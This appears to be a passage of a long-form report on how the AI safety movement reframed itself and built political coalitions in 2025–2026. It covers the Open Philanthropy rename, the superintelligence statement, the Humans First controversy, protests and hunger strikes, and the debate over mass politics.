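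In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The center had received more than $12 million from Open Philanthropy, according to The Dossier, a hostile newsletter.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives three reasons for the change. The foundation now worked with many donors besides Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and had raised more than $125 million from a dozen partners to reduce lead poisoning. People confused it with better-known organisations. It also no longer published notes of nearly every conversation with experts, so "Open" fitted less well. These reasons do not include the two years of bad press that preceded the change.

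Open Philanthropy's explanation for dropping its name does not mention effective altruism or the criticism of its AI grants. The explanation is still believable, because the leadership was already debating the name in February 2025, nine months before David Sacks complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But Politico's investigation came before that debate, and a foundation looking for new donors had good reason not to bring up a controversy. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks donors, complained that the explanation also left out Open Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit Tuna had formed at the end of 2024. Few Americans had heard of Open Philanthropy, so the foundation lost little by changing its name.

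Critics kept calling Anthropic effective altruist anyway. In *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, Orlowski (February 2026) attacked the principles Anthropic had written for Claude as an expression of the movement's agenda. He also said that a newspaper profile of Askell had exposed an influence "previously kept well hidden". He could not have accused Anthropic of hiding its beliefs if it had openly called itself effective altruist, though he could still have attacked them.

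### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Center for AI Safety said the statement had over 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

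Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed both the 2023 extinction statement and the 2025 call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The other famous signatories in 2023 were AI executives. In 2025 they included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the Pope's adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, also mentions evangelical leaders. Nobody could plausibly accuse this group of wanting rules to protect OpenAI from competitors, especially since the prohibition would apply to OpenAI too.

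Such different people could sign the statement partly because it left open who would decide that scientists agreed and how to measure public buy-in. One signatory, quoted by The Daily Beast, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Someone who expects scientists to agree in five years could sign it alongside someone who thinks they never will. A legislator turning the statement into a bill would have to choose between those views.

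### New words for the danger

The 2023 statement had named one danger, extinction, which the 2025 statement put last in a longer list. According to Gizmodo, that list began with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", followed by lost freedoms, lost dignity, national security and "even potential human extinction".

The institute moved further in this direction in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the agenda for a meeting that January, warned of a "race to replace" people as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs. In March the institute spent $8 million on "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign aimed at voters in five states, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. This was sensible marketing, given what polls show people fear most, and it fit what the institute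 already believed. Its chair, Max Tegmark, argued that a superintelligence could by definition replace every human job.

Other advocates preferred to talk about security, as Britain's government did when it renamed its AI institute. A reader of the blog by Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy, quoted an argument that safety is about the harm we might do to others, while security is about the harm we might suffer ourselves, which is what motivates governments. But "security" makes people think of hackers and foreign enemies, so it is easy to leave out the risk of losing control of one's own AI, as Howard Lutnick did in his instructions to America's renamed institute.

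Some advocates instead chose blunter language. One faction had tried to rename the field "AI notkilleveryoneism", and in September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Advocates also had little need to give up the phrase "AI safety", which Rethink Priorities had found to be popular in Britain.

### Unions, churches and Steve Bannon

The January meeting took place in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that about 90 people attended, none of whom knew who else was coming until they arrived. They included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. On 4 March the Future of Life Institute published the resulting declaration of 34 principles. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union, the consumer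 group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders signed it. Their demands included labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm.

Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that "this is the only issue where you've got Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader" on the same side. The newspaper noted that the new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. The Catholic Church also became involved. In July the Vatican hosted 30 Nobel laureates and about 20 leading AI researchers to discuss AI together with nuclear weapons, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

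Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* doubted that such a coalition could hold. Some of the industry's opponents think AI may kill everyone, while others dismiss that warning as industry hype. Campaigners against data centres often cite water use, a concern many safety advocates consider greatly exaggerated. People may also lose interest once they have stopped a data centre in their own town. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to connect the two causes with a bill to ban new data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. The ban could work as a bargaining position, but safety advocates' goals depend on the law that follows, and the coalition has not agreed on what that law should contain.

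#### Humans First

The riskiest alliance was with Donald Trump's supporters. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, began talking to Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety in the summer of 2025. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and the center lent it start-up money. The group was bipartisan at first. In April it chose Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who had helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021, as its chair. It decided to work only with conservatives, and its progressive staff left to form their own organisation.

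Critics called the group fake. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* described it as an effective altruist front and criticized it for leaving its founders off its website. In July, Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) cited a Fox News review of the incorporation papers, which listed the center's staff as the first employees. A local Green Party chapter had organised one of the group's protests, and several protests drew very few people.

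The critics were right about who started Humans First. The group had not hidden the loan, which its own strategist had confirmed to NBC News, but naming the founders on the website would have done no harm and would have answered half of the accusation. Allen said he had "not been head-hunted and stooged". A conservative who distrusts technology companies is no less sincere because a nonprofit helped pay for the meeting, but a senator's aide who gets a hundred phone calls about AI still has reason to ask who organised them.

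### From private advice to protest

For years most advocates took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game". Its results included parts of Biden's executive order, parts of the EU's AI Act, and Britain's AI institute. Then Trump revoked the order, and the EU set out to weaken and delay its law. Some advocates had already changed their minds about the approach in November 2023, when they learned that the board seats they had won through years of friendly relations with OpenAI were useless in a crisis.

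Felix De Simone came from environmental policy to organise for PauseAI US, which wants to halt frontier AI development. He said the climate movement had learned not to trust an industry or let it "set the narrative", while some safety advocates still divided AI companies into good guys and bad guys.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He had been to a short PauseAI protest and thought a company could easily ignore it, so he wanted to try "actually being annoying". *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the strikes got plenty of press coverage but no response from either company. PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience, which is one reason Reichstadter helped found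 another group, Stop AI.

The marches were small but growing. About 300 people walked past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google in late February 2026, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI organised the march with Pull the Plug, a new group whose founders include a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Many of the marchers were worried about water, their jobs or the theft of their artwork. Those the reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that week's biggest AI story, had not been following it. A San Francisco protest on 21 March, which Understanding AI called the largest AI safety protest in American history, drew at most a couple of hundred people.

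Protest also brought the movement closer to violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to a senior member of Stop AI. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the 20-year-old police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI and Stop AI had condemned violence after the November threat, and PauseAI did so again in April. Many of the people cheering the attack online had no connection to AI safety. Insiders know the difference between these people and safety advocates, but some people who hear the word "doomer" in a news report about the attack will not.

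Most advocates remain cautious. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) noticed that few advocates will consider drastic measures, despite how urgent they say the danger is. On 2 December 2026, however, Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of another hunger strike outside Anthropic.

### The argument over a mass movement

Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued against mass politics in September 2025. Useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology, he wrote, but a movement's members treat a new demand as a betrayal. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have been asking for something unworkable by the time he was writing. Its members would also be unable to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling.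 Leicht expected easier causes, such as hostility to big companies, to take over such a movement.

Leicht also thought that advocates would undermine the support they already had if they built a donor-funded movement. Senators voted down the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 partly because they believed the public's opposition was real. If donors had already been building a movement, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed that opposition as paid for. Leicht wanted narrow groups that speak for a real constituency. His model was Encode, which combined youth advocacy with support for laws against child sexual abuse material.

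Some of this has come true. About six months after he wrote, critics accused Humans First of being fake. But politicians have not dismissed public opinion on AI as something donors invented, and members of Congress are writing stricter bills than they were then. His point about changing demands applies less to a group like PauseAI, which has asked for roughly the same thing since 2023.

Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, feared that a broad alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the problem. Cathy Rogers, who studied the question for the research group Social Change Lab, was more hopeful about radicals. She pointed to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the group, but it made home insulation a prominent issue, and moderate campaigners then won policy changes. Leicht answers that moderates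 gain from radicals only when people can tell the two apart, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

Transformer's April article argued that the movement's habit of working privately had caused much of the distrust. In a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, one of the most common complaints was that the movement was "too insular." The article also cites Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, who thought the field had put too much into fundraising and back-room deals and neglected its public image. These criticisms fit the history of the capture accusation. Politico could write about a hidden network in 2023 because donors were paying for policy staff whom few voters had heard of. A group with a million members would have been much harder to describe that way.

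Recruiting a million members quickly takes money. In late November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were badly underfunded and could put more money to use within weeks. The most likely new donors are employees of AI companies. In July, Leicht predicted in *The Flood* that these employees would soon have fortunes to give away and only a handful of like-minded groups to give them to, which could provoke a new backlash. Anthropic's shares began trading in November. If its employees pay for a popular movement to regulate AI, Sacks will have a better argument than he had in 2025.

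Advocates who accept mass politics also disagree about whose politics to adopt. The manager of Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, who now advises Guardrails Alliance, wants to adopt the politics of the populist left. Her LessWrong post, *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), described AI safety as a fight against corporate power in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would be an ally. De Simone worries that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did, and wants to avoid that "at all costs". Separate groups for each side, like those that came out of Humans First, may avoid the problem, but The Dossier called that split a hydra growing new heads.

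### Whether the changes helped

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these changes made people more receptive to safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, and more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). But the institute was polling on its own principles, and it did not compare the new language with the old.

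The best evidence comes from conservative activists. In the spring of 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking him to require testing and government approval of the strongest models before release, according to F-NEWS's *Bannons KI-Aufstand*, a German summary of an Axios report. These requirements are stricter than anything in SB 53, and it is hard to imagine the same people signing a letter from Open Philanthropy. By September, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) was listing the populist right as a separate faction, though it attributed that faction's hostility to fear of what powerful corporations might do to the economy.

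Bannon, Beck and Humans First campaigned for months, but ordinary Republicans show no sign of having followed them. In Pew's surveys, Republicans' concern about AI hardly changed between 2025 and June 2026, though it might have fallen without the campaigning. Wiblin (2026), one of the best-known effective altruist broadcasters, argued in a late November post, *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, that most people already agree AI is moving dangerously fast but that "it isn't yet extremely important to them".
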